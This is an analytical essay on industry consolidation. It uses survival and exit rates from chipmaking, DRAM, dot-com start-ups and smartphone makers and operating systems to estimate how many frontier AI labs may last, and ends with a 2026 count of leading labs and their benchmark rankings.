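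Communications of the ACM quoted an estimate by Paolo Gargini, formerly of Intel, that a company needed annual revenue of around $30 billion or more to stay at the leading edge. The estimate is plausible. TSMC has usually spent 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on factories and equipment. At 40 percent, a company with $30 billion in revenue could spend $12 billion a year, enough for a new leading-edge factory every year or two. A company with $6 billion in revenue could spend $2.4 billion a year and would need four to eight years to pay for one factory, by which time the industry would have moved on by at least one generation.

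GlobalFoundries could stop competing to make the most advanced chips because it still had plenty of customers. In 2019, less than 5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity was for generations below 10 nanometres. Cars, cameras and many other products use older or more specialised chips, and even TSMC still offered a 20-year-old process. In about 2023, GlobalFoundries had 6 percent of the market for making other companies' chips. It therefore counts as a survivor if exit means bankruptcy, but not if exit means leaving leading-edge manufacturing.

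AMD gave up manufacturing but continued to design advanced processors, many of which TSMC made. An AI company could similarly build its products on another lab's models, and its customers might hardly notice.

The number of companies at the frontier also depends on the cut-off. Wong and Plummer named three companies that could make chips below 10 nanometres in large quantities. China's SMIC may have shipped small quantities of chips with some features of 7-nanometre technology by early 2022, so a looser definition would include four. Only TSMC and Samsung were making 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips in commercial volumes. TSMC was a year or two ahead of Samsung, so a strict definition would leave just TSMC.

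Intel lost its lead despite being large and well funded. Its 14-nanometre process was one year late and its 10-nanometre process three years late, and in 2023 Wong and Plummer expected the next process to be at least two years late. In about six years, Intel went from three years ahead of its rivals to three years behind. It began paying TSMC to make its most advanced chips, and in August 2025 the US government took a stake in Intel. Going into 2026, TSMC, Samsung and Intel still had the largest projects for new leading-edge factories in the United States. Intel originally budgeted about $20 billion for two factories in Arizona.

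ICLE argues that concentration in this market is misleading because each generation of chips is a new contest, in which a company that has fallen behind can overtake the leader. TSMC's rise past Intel supports this. But a company can compete only if it can still afford to. GlobalFoundries did not take part in the next generation, and by 2023 UMC, another Taiwanese manufacturer, had also chosen not to compete at the leading edge. The lead may change several times among a few companies while a new one still has little chance of joining them.

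### Did the whole industry consolidate?

Walden Rhines, who used to run the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, disputes the idea that chipmaking as a whole is shrinking to a few giants. In *Consolidation of the Semiconductor Industry* (Rhines, 2019), he points out that the combined market share of Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola fell from about 70 percent in 1966 to 53 percent seven years later. Over the next 40 years, the combined shares of the top five and top ten companies fell or stayed flat. The share of the top 50 declined between 2003 and 2014. Many new companies arrived with the integrated circuit, although experts had told *Time* in 1958 to expect six or seven major producers.

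Turnover was high even though concentration was not rising. More than half of the companies that had ever been in the top ten had left it, and only Texas Instruments had stayed there for the full 50 years that Rhines examined. First place passed from Texas Instruments to NEC and then to Intel, each with roughly the same market share.

Rhines's figures are compatible with heavy consolidation in DRAM and leading-edge logic, because the industry contains many separate markets. Suppose it had ten markets of equal size, each with three equal companies that sold nothing in the other nine. Each market would have an HHI of 3,333, but the industry as a whole would have 30 equal companies and an HHI of 333. If new kinds of chip keep appearing, as new kinds of laser did, the industry can gain companies while each older market loses them.

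Many of the new entrants have also been design companies. A company that designs chips and pays someone else to make them does not need a $20 billion factory, and Wong and Plummer describe this kind of business as the one part of the American industry that still has many start-ups. But these companies depend on the few manufacturers that can make advanced chips, and those manufacturers tend to favour large customers such as Apple when capacity is short. The total number of chip companies therefore overstates how many independent sources of advanced chips there are.

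The data also end too early to show whether the pattern has lasted. The top ten's share rose modestly from 2016 to 2018. Rhines attributed this partly to unusually high memory prices and strong demand for Intel's server chips. He may be right, but it would take a few more years of data to tell whether the rise was temporary. The AI boom has since sent a large share of the world's chip spending to one designer, Nvidia.

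Rhines accepts that some markets consolidate and stay that way for a long time if the product is cheap to transport and companies can sell it worldwide without many trade barriers. His examples are DRAM and hard disk drives. Disk-drive makers numbered 85 at their peak, and by 2017 three companies had almost all of the sales. Even then, their position was not secure, because solid-state storage was replacing disks and Samsung, which was not one of the three, was becoming the leader in solid-state storage.

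AI models are even cheaper to transport than memory chips, since customers can use them over the internet. By Rhines's reasoning, the market for the most capable general-purpose models should consolidate as the DRAM market did, unless governments keep foreign models out. The whole chip industry is a better comparison for a broader question, such as how many companies will make money from AI of any kind.

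### Converting the counts into yearly rates

The number of major DRAM suppliers fell from 20 to six over about 26 years, from 1995 to 2021. The survival formula converts this into a yearly rate:

1 − (6/20)^(1/26) = 0.045

The number of companies therefore fell by an average of 4.5 percent a year. This is a net rate, because it combines companies that left with companies that joined. If a share *h* of the existing companies exits in a year, and new companies equal to a share *e* of the starting number enter, the net decline *d* is

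d = h − e

If no new companies joined, the exit rate would also be 4.5 percent a year, and 79 percent of companies would survive five years. If new companies joined at 2 percent a year, the exit rate would have to be 6.5 percent to produce the same decline, and 71 percent would survive five years.

Comparing the producers in 1995 with those in 2021 misses Elpida's failure, because the company was formed after 1995 and had gone by 2021. Its creation replaced Hitachi and NEC as separate producers with one new company, so two exits and one entry reduced the number of producers by only one.

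| Group | Change | Yearly rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten US chip sellers, 1955–75 (Langlois and Steinmueller) | 10 to 3 | 5.8% | Leaders dropping out of the top ten |
| Major DRAM suppliers, 1995–2021 (IC Insights) | 20 to 6 | 4.5% | Net fall in the number of companies |
| Leading-edge logic makers, 2001–23 (final count from Wong and Plummer) | 20 to 3 | 8.3% | Net fall in the number of companies |

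The logic figure is the least certain because its starting count is rough. If the true count in 2001 was 26, the rate would be 9.3 percent.

An average over 26 years also doesn't show that companies can leave at nearly the same time. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba and Mitsubishi, five large Japanese companies, were all making DRAM at the start of 1998. At an exit rate of 4.5 percent a year, about four of them should have remained five years later. By the end of 2002, none was still an independent producer of standard DRAM. They had faced the same fall in prices and the same competition from Samsung and Micron, so their chances of survival were linked.

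A net rate is enough to forecast how many frontier labs there will be in 2031 if new labs enter about as often as new DRAM makers did. Forecasting whether today's labs will be among them requires the exit rate, for which the DRAM figure of 4.5 percent is only a minimum.

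## Counting survivors among dot-com companies

The internet boom of the late 1990s produced thousands of dot-coms, companies that did most of their business online. Many spent investors' money for years without making a profit, so they resemble today's AI start-ups more closely than the chip divisions of large electronics companies did. The boom ended in March 2000, when share prices began to fall on the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange that listed many dot-coms. Roughly half of the dot-coms failed, but Tim Laseter, David Kirsch and Brent Goldfarb report in strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* that people they asked informally usually guessed about 90 percent.

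### A sample that includes the failures

Famous companies and companies that had already raised money are poor samples for estimating survival. In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) used the files of one venture capital fund in the north-eastern United States, which invested in young companies in return for shares. Entrepreneurs sent the fund 1,142 proposals between 1998 and 2002, and the researchers followed them through 2004, whether or not anyone had invested.

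The sample excluded 139 businesses that did not depend on the internet, 205 that never had a website with something to buy, and ten with incomplete data. Of the remaining 788 firms, 376, or 48 percent, were still operating in 2004. Counting those 205 as failures would lower the survival rate to 38 percent.

The researchers counted a firm as a survivor if customers could still get the service in its proposal from the same company or from one that had bought it. When a firm's website had disappeared or belonged to someone else, they used the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, to confirm the exit and date it. For abandoned sites that were still online, they used the date of the last change. For 63 firms, they could see neither the current site nor an archived one. They counted all 63 as exits and gave them random dates from 2000 to 2004. The random dates affect the yearly rates but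 not the total.

The proposals sent to one fund may not be typical. To check, the researchers compared the firms that other venture capitalists had backed, about a tenth of the sample, with venture-backed technology companies in general. The two groups were similar on most measures, including the amount raised. Some evidence suggested that the fund had received weaker proposals than average, which would make survival look too low. But a firm founded in 1996 could be in the sample only if it had lasted long enough to write to the fund, which makes survival among the older firms look too high.

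### From 48 percent to a yearly exit rate

A press release from the University of Maryland, the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006), describes 48 percent as the five-year survival rate. On that basis the yearly exit rate is

1 − 0.48^(1/5) = 0.137

or 13.7 percent. The description is loose, because the firms had started at different times and some were only two or three years old in 2004. But the yearly rates in the paper lead to the same result. Firms exited at 6 percent in 2000, 15 percent in both 2001 and 2002, 13 percent in 2003 and 19 percent in 2004. The chance of getting through all five years was therefore

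0.94 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.87 × 0.81 = 0.48

Goldfarb and colleagues also grouped the firms by age and adjusted for those too young to have reached five years. This method gave a five-year survival rate of 53 percent, or an exit rate of 11.9 percent a year. They judged dot-com exit rates to be similar to or lower than those in the early car, tyre and television industries.

A Wall Street Journal article, which skirchner (2006) quotes at length in *‘Bubble’ Revisionism*, put the failure rate higher, at "roughly 20% a year", and also reported that nearly half the companies had survived. At that rate, only 33 percent of firms would survive five years, so the two figures don't fit together over that period. In the paper, only the 2004 rate comes close to 20 percent. The 20 percent rate does suit firms that started at the end of the boom.

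| Year the firm started | Number of firms | Gone by the end of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 or earlier | 54 | 35% |
| 1997 | 52 | 42% |
| 1998 | 113 | 42% |
| 1999 | 217 | 50% |
| 2000 | 231 | 65% |
| 2001 | 109 | 56% |

After their first calendar year, the firms that started in 2000 and 2001 disappeared at about 22 percent a year. A forecaster could reasonably use an annual rate of 20 percent for late entrants to a boom and 14 percent for the whole group.

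Neither rate fully answers the question of control, because the study counted 57 acquired firms as survivors. The researchers tried to find out which of these sales were rescues, but every announcement described the sale favorably. If all 57 count as exits, the survival rate falls to 40 percent and the annual exit rate rises to 16.5 percent.

### Did money help companies survive?

About 59 percent of the firms reported no outside funding, and 47 percent of these survived. Of the firms that raised up to $1.1 million, 41 percent survived, as did 67 percent of the 40 best-funded firms, which raised at least $25 million each. Goldfarb and colleagues thought the last figure might be high because few firms that started after 2000 raised that much. Once they took account of when each firm started and how it planned to make money, they found no statistically significant link between funding and survival.

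This was surprising, because venture capitalists try to pick the best companies and then help run them. One possible explanation is that they also close companies. A founder may be happy to keep running a small, modestly profitable website, but an investor who needs a large return may prefer to shut it down and recover what is left.

We can learn little from this result about companies as rich as the frontier labs. After the adjustments, the 40 best-funded firms still had an estimated yearly exit risk 32 percent lower than firms with no funding. With so few firms, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the analysis could also easily have missed a real benefit. The best-funded company in the sample had raised $264 million, a small sum by the standards of frontier AI.

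### Why investors backed too few companies

Many dot-coms followed a strategy called Get Big Fast, which meant spending heavily on advertising and capacity and worrying about profits later. The idea was that the first company to win a large share of a new online market would keep it. This can work when a service becomes more useful as more people join, as eBay does for buyers and sellers. An online shop that sells new goods doesn't get this benefit.

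Webvan, an online grocer, shows how badly the strategy could go wrong. Laseter, Kirsch and Goldfarb report that it had $395,000 in revenue and lost $35.1 million in the first half of 1999. It nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated warehouses, each able to handle the sales of 18 supermarkets. It built three, ran them at 30 to 40 percent of capacity, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

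Goldfarb and colleagues explain the popularity of Get Big Fast with a model in which investors copy one another. Venture capitalists take turns considering a start-up, which may suit a large investment, a small one or none. Each receives a private hint about which is best that is right half the time. Each also sees how much earlier investors put in, but not their hints or, for a long time, their results.

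In the paper's worked example, investors begin with a belief that large opportunities are the most common, and the first five all invest heavily. Suppose the sixth gets a hint that a small investment would be better. Judging only by what the others did, this investor would put the chance that the start-up suits a large investment at 46.3 percent, and a small one at 22.3 percent. A hint of "small" has a 50 percent chance of appearing if small is right and a 25 percent chance if large is right. The investor therefore compares

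large: 0.463 × 0.25 = 0.116

small: 0.223 × 0.50 = 0.111

and invests heavily despite the hint. After only four large investments, small would have won by 0.117 to 0.114. From the sixth investor onwards, everyone invests heavily whatever their hint, so their choices give later investors no new information. Economists call this a cascade, and it can last until the results of the early investments come in.

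Those results took years to appear. After the Christmas season of 1998, the press judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers, and it began to judge them mainly by profits only after Christmas 1999. The average venture investment in an internet company almost quadrupled between early 1996 and the summer of 2000. Entrepreneurs who believed in Get Big Fast had little reason to challenge a company that had already raised a lot of money. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore argue that too few companies entered, and that survival was high partly because the existing ones had less competition.

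In the model, venture capitalists switch to smaller investments when the large ones fail, but their backers see only that start-ups are failing and cannot tell the large investments from the small. The backers also know that venture capitalists may keep investing for too long, because they share in profits but not in losses. The backers therefore withdraw their money just as the venture capitalists are starting to choose better projects, which turns a correction into a crash. In reality, new commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

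The evidence for the cascade is better than the evidence for too little entry. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that high survival is their only evidence that too few firms entered, and survival could be high for other reasons. They also concede that the uninformed investors in the model are more like people who buy shares on the stock market than the large institutions that finance venture funds.

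Wang (2006), in *Technological Innovation and Market Turbulence*, explains the crash differently, arguing that the internet was especially useful to retailers that already had stores, stock and customers. New companies were quick to use it, but established retailers gradually learned to sell online and forced many of the newcomers out. Online-only companies' share of American online retail sales fell from half in 1999 to a quarter in 2003, although total online sales kept growing.

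Both explanations could be right, and they suggest different risks for AI labs. If Wang is right, an independent lab should worry most about large technology companies that can add AI to products people already use. The cascade model implies that a well-run lab could lose its funding because investors lost money on other labs.

### Acquired, delisted or still running

Among companies that went public, mergers and acquisitions were more common than failures. *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs* (Cockburn and Wagner, 2007) followed 356 internet and software companies that listed on the Nasdaq between February 1998 and August 2001. By March 2005, 37 percent were still trading and 38 percent had merged or been acquired. The exchange had delisted the other 25 percent for business failure, which included bankruptcy and a share price stuck below $1.

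Most of these companies listed in 1999 or 2000, so their record covers about five years. Assuming a five-year record, they left the exchange at a rate of 18 percent a year, about 11 points through mergers and 7 through delisting.

Mergers and delistings also happened to different kinds of companies. Those that used up their cash quickly were much more likely to be delisted, but no more likely to merge. Companies with higher operating profits were more likely to merge and less likely to be delisted, and venture-backed companies were also more likely to merge. A successful AI lab might similarly face little risk of bankruptcy but a considerable risk of takeover. Cockburn and Wagner also estimated that listing when the Nasdaq index was 1,000 points higher reduced a company's chance of survival by almost 30 percent.

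Wang cites a broader count by Webmergers.com, a firm that tracked dot-com sales and closures. Investors had funded between 7,000 and 10,000 substantial dot-coms. Between the spring of 2000 and the spring of 2003, owners sold at least 3,892 of them, and 962 closed or declared bankruptcy. The yearly exit rate was 20 to 33 percent if sales count as exits and 3 to 5 percent if they do not, depending on the starting number. Some of the sales were probably rescues of failing companies, so the lower range understates how many were in trouble.

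Closures were also concentrated in a short period. Datamation's *cyberphobia subsiding as strong web firms emerge* reports Webmergers' count of 345 shutdowns and bankruptcies in the first half of 2001 and 93 in the first half of 2002. In the sample of proposals, by contrast, exits continued at a fairly steady rate and were highest in 2004. Companies that depended on investors' money may have closed soon after it stopped, while small firms that had never had any could last longer.

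Business-to-business online marketplaces did somewhat better. Laseter, Kirsch and Goldfarb report that, of nearly 2,000 launched during the boom, 55 percent were still active two years after the stock market bottomed in September 2002. If the typical marketplace opened in late 1999, the exit rate over those five years was about 11 percent a year.

| Group | Share left after about five years | Yearly exit rate | Does a sale count as an exit? |
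|---|---|---|---|
| Internet start-ups (Goldfarb and colleagues) | 48% | 13.7% | No |
| The same start-ups, recalculated | 40% | 16.5% | Yes |
| Listed internet and software companies (Cockburn and Wagner) | 37% | 18% | Yes |
| Business marketplaces (strategy+business) | 55% | 11% | Probably not |

The 16.5 and 18 percent rates are the better starting points for a forecast of who will control AI. A buyer also decides what happens to the acquired company's promises, including its privacy promises to customers.

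### Why shareholders lost so much more

About half of the start-ups survived, but the Dow Jones index of internet shares fell 93 percent from its peak, according to Wang. The Nasdaq as a whole, which included many older technology companies, lost $4.4 trillion in value.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect, and those expectations can collapse without forcing a company to close. Suppose investors will pay 20 times the yearly profit they expect a company to reach. If they expect $50 million, the company is worth $1 billion. If they later expect $3.5 million, it is worth $70 million, or 93 percent less, but it still makes a profit and has no reason to shut down.

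Investors had also put in most of their money near the market's peak. According to CNNMoney's *The $1.7 trillion dot.com lesson* (2000), 34 web companies raised $1 billion by listing in 1997, and 292 raised $24.1 billion in 1999. The 1997 companies, which had raised far less, were together still worth far more than their offering prices in November 2000, well into the crash.

A survival rate counts a tiny website and Webvan equally, but investors' losses depend on how much money went into each firm. Goldfarb and colleagues examined the 138 firms in their sample that had raised at least $3 million each, for a total of $2.92 billion. By 2004, half had closed, 17 had been sold or listed, and 52 were still private. On generous assumptions, investors in the firms that had closed, been sold or listed earned a return of minus 44.5 percent a year. Survivors were also rarely leaders, since only 61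 of the 376 in the full sample had one of the 100,000 most popular websites.

### Who still led after ten years

Search became highly concentrated even though many dot-coms survived. Thomas Haigh, in Haigh and Kirsch's *Industry Emergence*, names Yahoo, Magellan, Excite, AltaVista, Lycos and Infoseek as the companies that created the business of finding things on the web in the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade, such companies were trying to become portals, sites that offered news, email, shopping and much else on one page, while Google focused on search. Haigh calls the portal strategy disastrous and blames it on the stock market's enthusiasm for rapid growth.

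By November 2009, according to Comscore (2009), Google had 65.6 percent of American searches, Yahoo 17.5, Microsoft 10.3, Ask 3.8 and AOL 2.8. The HHI was

65.6² + 17.5² + 10.3² + 3.8² + 2.8² ≈ 4,740

which is equivalent to 2.1 equal firms. Even this overstates the number of independent search engines. AOL was using Google's, and Yahoo had agreed that July to replace its own with Microsoft's. Yahoo was the only one of Haigh's six pioneers still among the five leaders. If they all led in 1995, they lost their places at an average of 12 percent a year.

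The largest web companies of 1999 did better when judged by total visitors. AOL, Yahoo, Microsoft, Lycos and Excite were among the most visited that year. In Comscore's American ranking for December 2008, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL came second, third and fourth, while Lycos and Excite had dropped out of the top seven. Three of the five therefore remained after nine years, a yearly loss of 5.5 percent, which is close to the 5.8 percent for leading American chip sellers between 1955 and 1975. Five companies are too few for a precise rate, and this count includes AOL as a survivor even though it lost its independence when it merged with Time Warner in 2001.

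Google came first in the 2008 ranking but had been a year-old start-up in 1999. Facebook was founded in 2004, and by September 2009 Comscore ranked it fifth, with 95 million American visitors a month.

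## Counting survivors among phone makers and mobile operating systems

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about 3 percent of them in 2013, but it never went out of business. Several other early leaders also lost their position while their companies carried on. The industry contains two markets with very different histories. Many companies make phones, but nearly all phones run on one of two operating systems, Google's Android and Apple's iOS. (An operating system is the basic software that runs a device and its apps.)

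### The leading phone makers of 2007

Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. The table shows how seven phone makers of that time did over the next six years. Most of the shares come from two releases by the market research firm Gartner (2009, 2014).

| Company | Smartphone share, 2007 | Smartphone share, 2013 | What happened to its phone business |
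|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 49.4% | about 3% | Nokia sold it to Microsoft in 2014 |
| RIM, maker of the BlackBerry | 9.6% | 1.9% | RIM, by then renamed BlackBerry, gave up making phones in 2016 and turned to software |
| Motorola | about 6.5% (last quarter) | about 1.4% | Google bought it in 2012 and sold it to Lenovo in 2014 |
| Sharp | 5.6% | below 4.5% | Foxconn took control of the whole company in 2016 |
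| HTC | 3.0% (own brand only) | below 4.5% | Google hired about 2,000 of its staff in 2018 |
| Apple | 2.7% | 15.6% | Apple remained a leading maker |
| Palm | 9% of US sales (last quarter) | none | HP bought Palm in 2010 and dropped its phones in 2011 |

The 2007 figures for Motorola and Palm come from the research firm Canalys, as reported by Neowin and PalmInfocenter's *Smartphones Showed Strong Growth in 2007*. Nokia's 2013 share is an estimate based on figures from the research firm IDC, which found that 3.3 percent of smartphones ran Microsoft's Windows Phone and that Nokia made 89 percent of those. Motorola's share is based on subtracting Lenovo's 2013 sales, 43.9 million in the earlier release, from the 57.4 million that Gartner (2015) gave for Lenovo and Motorola together.

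Canalys's four largest makers in the last quarter of 2007 were Nokia, RIM, Apple and Motorola. At the end of 2013 all four companies were still in business, although Motorola had split in two. Three of the four phone businesses still had the same owner. Only Apple was still one of the four largest makers, so the group lost its places at an average yearly rate of

1 − (1/4)^(1/6) = 0.206

or about 21 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the leading American chip sellers of 1955 to 1975. Four companies are very few, and it is easier to drop out of a top four than a top ten. The count also begins just as the iPhone arrived, which makes turnover look higher than it would from a more ordinary year. But turnover continued after the new kind of phone had won. Between 2013 and 2016, Oppo and BBK replaced LG and Lenovo among the five largest makers in the rankings of Gartner (2017), a loss of 16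 percent a year.

RIM's decline was hard to see in its sales. They almost doubled in 2008, the first full year after the iPhone's release, and its market share rose to 16.6 percent. Even in 2013, RIM sold 58 percent more phones than in 2007, but the market had grown almost eightfold over the same period, so its share had fallen by four-fifths. A forecaster who judged AI labs by their revenue growth could similarly miss that a lab was falling behind.

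Nokia's position also looked much better in counts of all phones. It had 37.8 percent of that wider market in 2007, according to Fierce Wireless' *1.53b handsets shipped in 2007*, and 13.9 percent in 2013, when it was still second only to Samsung. By then, most of the phones it sold were cheap, older-style models.

The companies that took over were mostly large and well established. Samsung's share of smartphone sales rose from 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2007 to 31 percent in 2013, and the other newcomers to the top five were Huawei, LG and Lenovo. Start-ups joined them later, including Xiaomi, which was founded in 2010 and was the world's fifth-largest smartphone maker by the last quarter of 2014.

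Google's deal with HTC resembles the hire-and-license deals that large technology companies have since made with AI labs. Google paid $1.1 billion to hire much of the team that had designed HTC's phones and to license HTC's technology. HTC stayed independent and kept its brand.

### How apps and users reduced the field to two systems

The rankings of mobile operating systems changed even more completely than those of phone makers. PalmInfocenter's *Worldwide Smartphone Sales Grew 3.7% Last Quarter* reproduces Gartner's figures for the early years.

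| Operating system | 2007 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian, used mainly by Nokia | 63.5% | 52.4% | under 1% |
| Windows | 12.0% | 11.8% | 3.2% |
| BlackBerry | 9.6% | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| Linux (includes the first Android phones in 2008) | 9.6% | 8.1% | under 1% without Android |
| iOS | 2.7% | 8.2% | 15.6% |
| Palm OS | 1.4% | 1.8% | under 1% |
| Android | not yet on sale | counted under Linux | 78.4% |

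The older mobile operating systems declined slowly at first. Fortune (2010), citing Gartner's figures, reported that Symbian still had 46.9 percent of the market in 2009. By 2013, every system on the market in 2007 except iOS had shrunk to a few percent or disappeared.

Apps were a large part of the reason. A developer who has written an app for one system must largely rewrite it for another, and the rewriting costs the same however many people use the second system. Suppose it costs $200,000, and the app earns 10 cents for each person on that system. The developer needs two million users to break even. A system with 1.9 million users doesn't get the app, so some people who want it buy a different phone next time. The system might then have 1.7 million users, and developers who need 1.8 million stop writing for it, which drives away more users. Growth also builds on itself, because new users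 attract apps that attract more users.

Economists call this an indirect network effect. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined it in an investigation of Apple that ended in October 2025. Its *Final decision report* describes a "chicken and egg" problem for any new system, which needs users to attract developers and apps to attract users. Microsoft, Samsung and Mozilla each told the CMA that their systems had failed because too few developers wrote for them. Amazon's Fire Phone, which also had a narrow choice of apps, lasted about a year in Britain. The accounts agree with one another and with what developers told the CMA, although companies may prefer to blame a shortage of apps when people disliked a phone for other reasons.

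The same reasoning explains why two systems survived instead of one. In the example, a system with 50 million users would bring the developer $5 million and one with 500 million would bring $50 million. Both amounts easily justify spending $200,000, so the developer makes the app for the smaller system too. Most people use only one of the two systems, so a developer has to be on both to reach everyone. Of 55 developers that gave evidence to the CMA, 54 offered their apps on both. Once each system had nearly all the popular apps, people had little reason to switch for apps. Only 14 percent of people who had switched between iOS and Android gave the choice of apps as a reason.

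The number of systems that survive depends on how many can attract enough users to repay developers, so it need not be two, and governments can change it. After American sanctions cut Huawei off from Google's apps in 2019, the company built its own system, HarmonyOS, which has many users in China. Elsewhere the same two systems have led since 2013. In October 2025 the CMA (2025) gave both of them "strategic market status", which under British law requires substantial and entrenched market power.

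### How many phone makers can share two systems

Phone makers became less concentrated while operating systems became more so. Gartner's 2013 shares give operating systems an HHI of about 6,400, equivalent to 1.6 systems of equal size. For phone makers in the same year, the HHI was between 1,270 and 1,450, equivalent to seven or eight makers of equal size. The range depends on how the smaller companies divided their sales. In 2007 the makers' HHI had been at least 2,580, mostly because of Nokia.

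Android made this possible. A phone maker that uses it gets an operating system and more than a million apps without persuading any developers, so the main cost of entry is the phone itself, which other companies will manufacture. Leaving Android is much harder. Anyone may copy and alter its code, but a version that fails Google's compatibility rules loses Google's own apps, including the Play Store, where most Android users get their other apps. Google also pays many phone makers a share of its advertising revenue, and the CMA thought a new system could not match those payments.

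At the peak in 2017, more than 700 smartphone brands were on sale. Counterpoint Research's *Nearly 500 Brands Exited Smartphone Market During 2017-2023* (2023) put the number at almost 250 by September 2023. It counted every brand that had sold any phones during the year, in a survey of more than 70 countries. The net decline was

1 − (250/700)^(1/6) = 0.158

or 16 percent a year. Almost all of it came from local brands, such as Micromax in India and Symphony in Bangladesh. Many of these sold phones that another company had designed and made, and they could not afford the research and advertising of the large brands. Longer intervals between purchases and the change from 4G to 5G networks also hurt them.

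Thubron reports in *Nearly 500 smartphone brands have left the market since 2017* that the number of global brands stayed at a little over 30. The number of local brands fell by about 17 percent a year while the number of global brands hardly fell at all, so the average rate of 16 percent describes neither group. Some global brands left, including LG, but others arrived, such as the British company Nothing, which released its first phone in 2022.

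A brand can also outlast the business behind it. The Nokia name returned to smartphones by early 2017 on devices from HMD, a separate company. Someone counting brands would record this as a comeback by the old leader, although Nokia itself by then made network equipment.

### Microsoft's purchase of Nokia's phone business

Microsoft had one of the most widely used phone systems in 2007 and far more money than it needed to stay in the market. In April 2014 it paid $9.4 billion for Nokia's phone business, which came with $1.5 billion in cash. The annual report containing Microsoft's *Shareholder Letter* for 2015 shows how quickly the purchase failed. The business had an operating loss of $692 million in roughly its first two months under Microsoft. In the financial year ending in June 2015, Microsoft wrote off $7.5 billion of its phone business, nearly as much as it had paid for Nokia's, net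 of the cash.

This did the parent company little harm. Microsoft still made a profit of $12.2 billion that year and ended it with $96.5 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could have paid for years of further losses, but it chose to withdraw. In May 2016 it sold its basic phone business for $350 million, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Microsoft laying off up to 1,850*. A week later Microsoft (2016) announced that it would cut up to 1,850 smartphone jobs and take another charge of about $950 million.

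Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, wrote in October 2017 that the company had also paid developers and written apps for them, but that the "volume of users is too low for most companies to invest" (quoted in Meyer, 2017). A payment can cover the cost of writing an app, but the developer also has to keep updating it for years, which is worthwhile only if enough people use it.

Money was useful to Google, however. Its payments helped keep phone makers on Android, and it could recover the cost from advertising because so many people searched on Android phones. Microsoft had no comparable income from phones. A rich parent company may likewise give up on an AI lab whose models attract few users.

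### Which part of AI resembles an operating system?

An AI model lacks the features that protected iOS and Android. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans pointed out that a company can build a product on any lab's model by sending requests to it over the internet, and that the product's users don't know or care which model it uses. About half a dozen organisations then had models of similar ability. Evans knew of no way for one of them to gain a lead the others could never match, though this might change if models learned continuously from their users.

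In this respect a model is more like a processor chip than an operating system. Evans thought rising costs might still leave only a few labs, as they did in chipmaking. But those labs would not necessarily have much power over the products built on their models. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, but app developers don't have to write a special version of their apps for TSMC.

An AI assistant that connects people to other companies' services could be more like an operating system. OpenAI has proposed that people use their ChatGPT accounts this way, for example to order groceries or look for a house. If companies had to write separate software for each assistant, and most people used only one, more users might attract more developers and vice versa, as happened on phones. Evans doubted this would happen, because supporting two assistants takes much less code than writing both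 an iPhone app and an Android app, and AI can write the code. If the cost in the earlier example fell from $200,000 to $20,000, a system would need only 200,000 users to be worth a developer's time.

Apple and Google could also keep this role, since they control the phones on which many people use AI. The CMA concluded that AI was unlikely to weaken Apple's position much within five years. Of the 33 investor reports on Apple it had read, 19 mentioned AI and none expected serious disruption. But investors could also have found little wrong with RIM's results in 2008.

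In AI, the closest equivalent to a phone maker is a company that sells products built on someone else's model. It avoids the cost of training a model and can enter the market quickly, but so can its competitors. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives such a company something like Android's free code. Google still has control over Android phone makers through its app store, but a lab that has published its parameters has no such control over the companies that use them.

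Frontier labs fall between phone makers and mobile operating systems. They have less protection than iOS or Android as long as customers can easily change models, so they could lose their lead as quickly as Nokia and RIM did. But Xiaomi joined the leading phone makers within five years partly because Google had already paid for the operating system. A new frontier lab has to pay for its own model, which should make the leading labs harder to displace, so the phone makers' rates of 16 to 21 percent a year are probably too high for frontier labs.

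## Counting today's frontier AI companies and who owns them

In late 2026 the number of frontier labs was one, three or at least five, depending on the cut-off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet most reasonable cut-offs. The companies just behind them, including Meta, SpaceX, Amazon and several Chinese labs, are harder to classify.

### How the cut-off changes the count

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests in its Intelligence Index. On November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was third with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 59, so the top four models came from three companies.

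Results on the same index were different three weeks earlier. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI made all the top five models, which scored up to 58. Google's best model scored 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 46.

More companies qualify if a lab only has to lead one test. Of the nine tests in the October index, Anthropic's models led four, OpenAI's led two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's led one each. The overall leader also depends on who designs the tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance.

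A cut-off in months is based on how long ago the best available model was only as good as a lab's current one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Google was less than six weeks behind, since no model in the October index scored as high as Gemini 4 Carbon did in November. A three-month limit would exclude Moonshot by two days.

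SpaceX is harder to place. In August its Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's best model and one point below Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Ergo later matched Fable 5's score. If SpaceX released nothing better by December, it was about as far behind as Amazon, or further.

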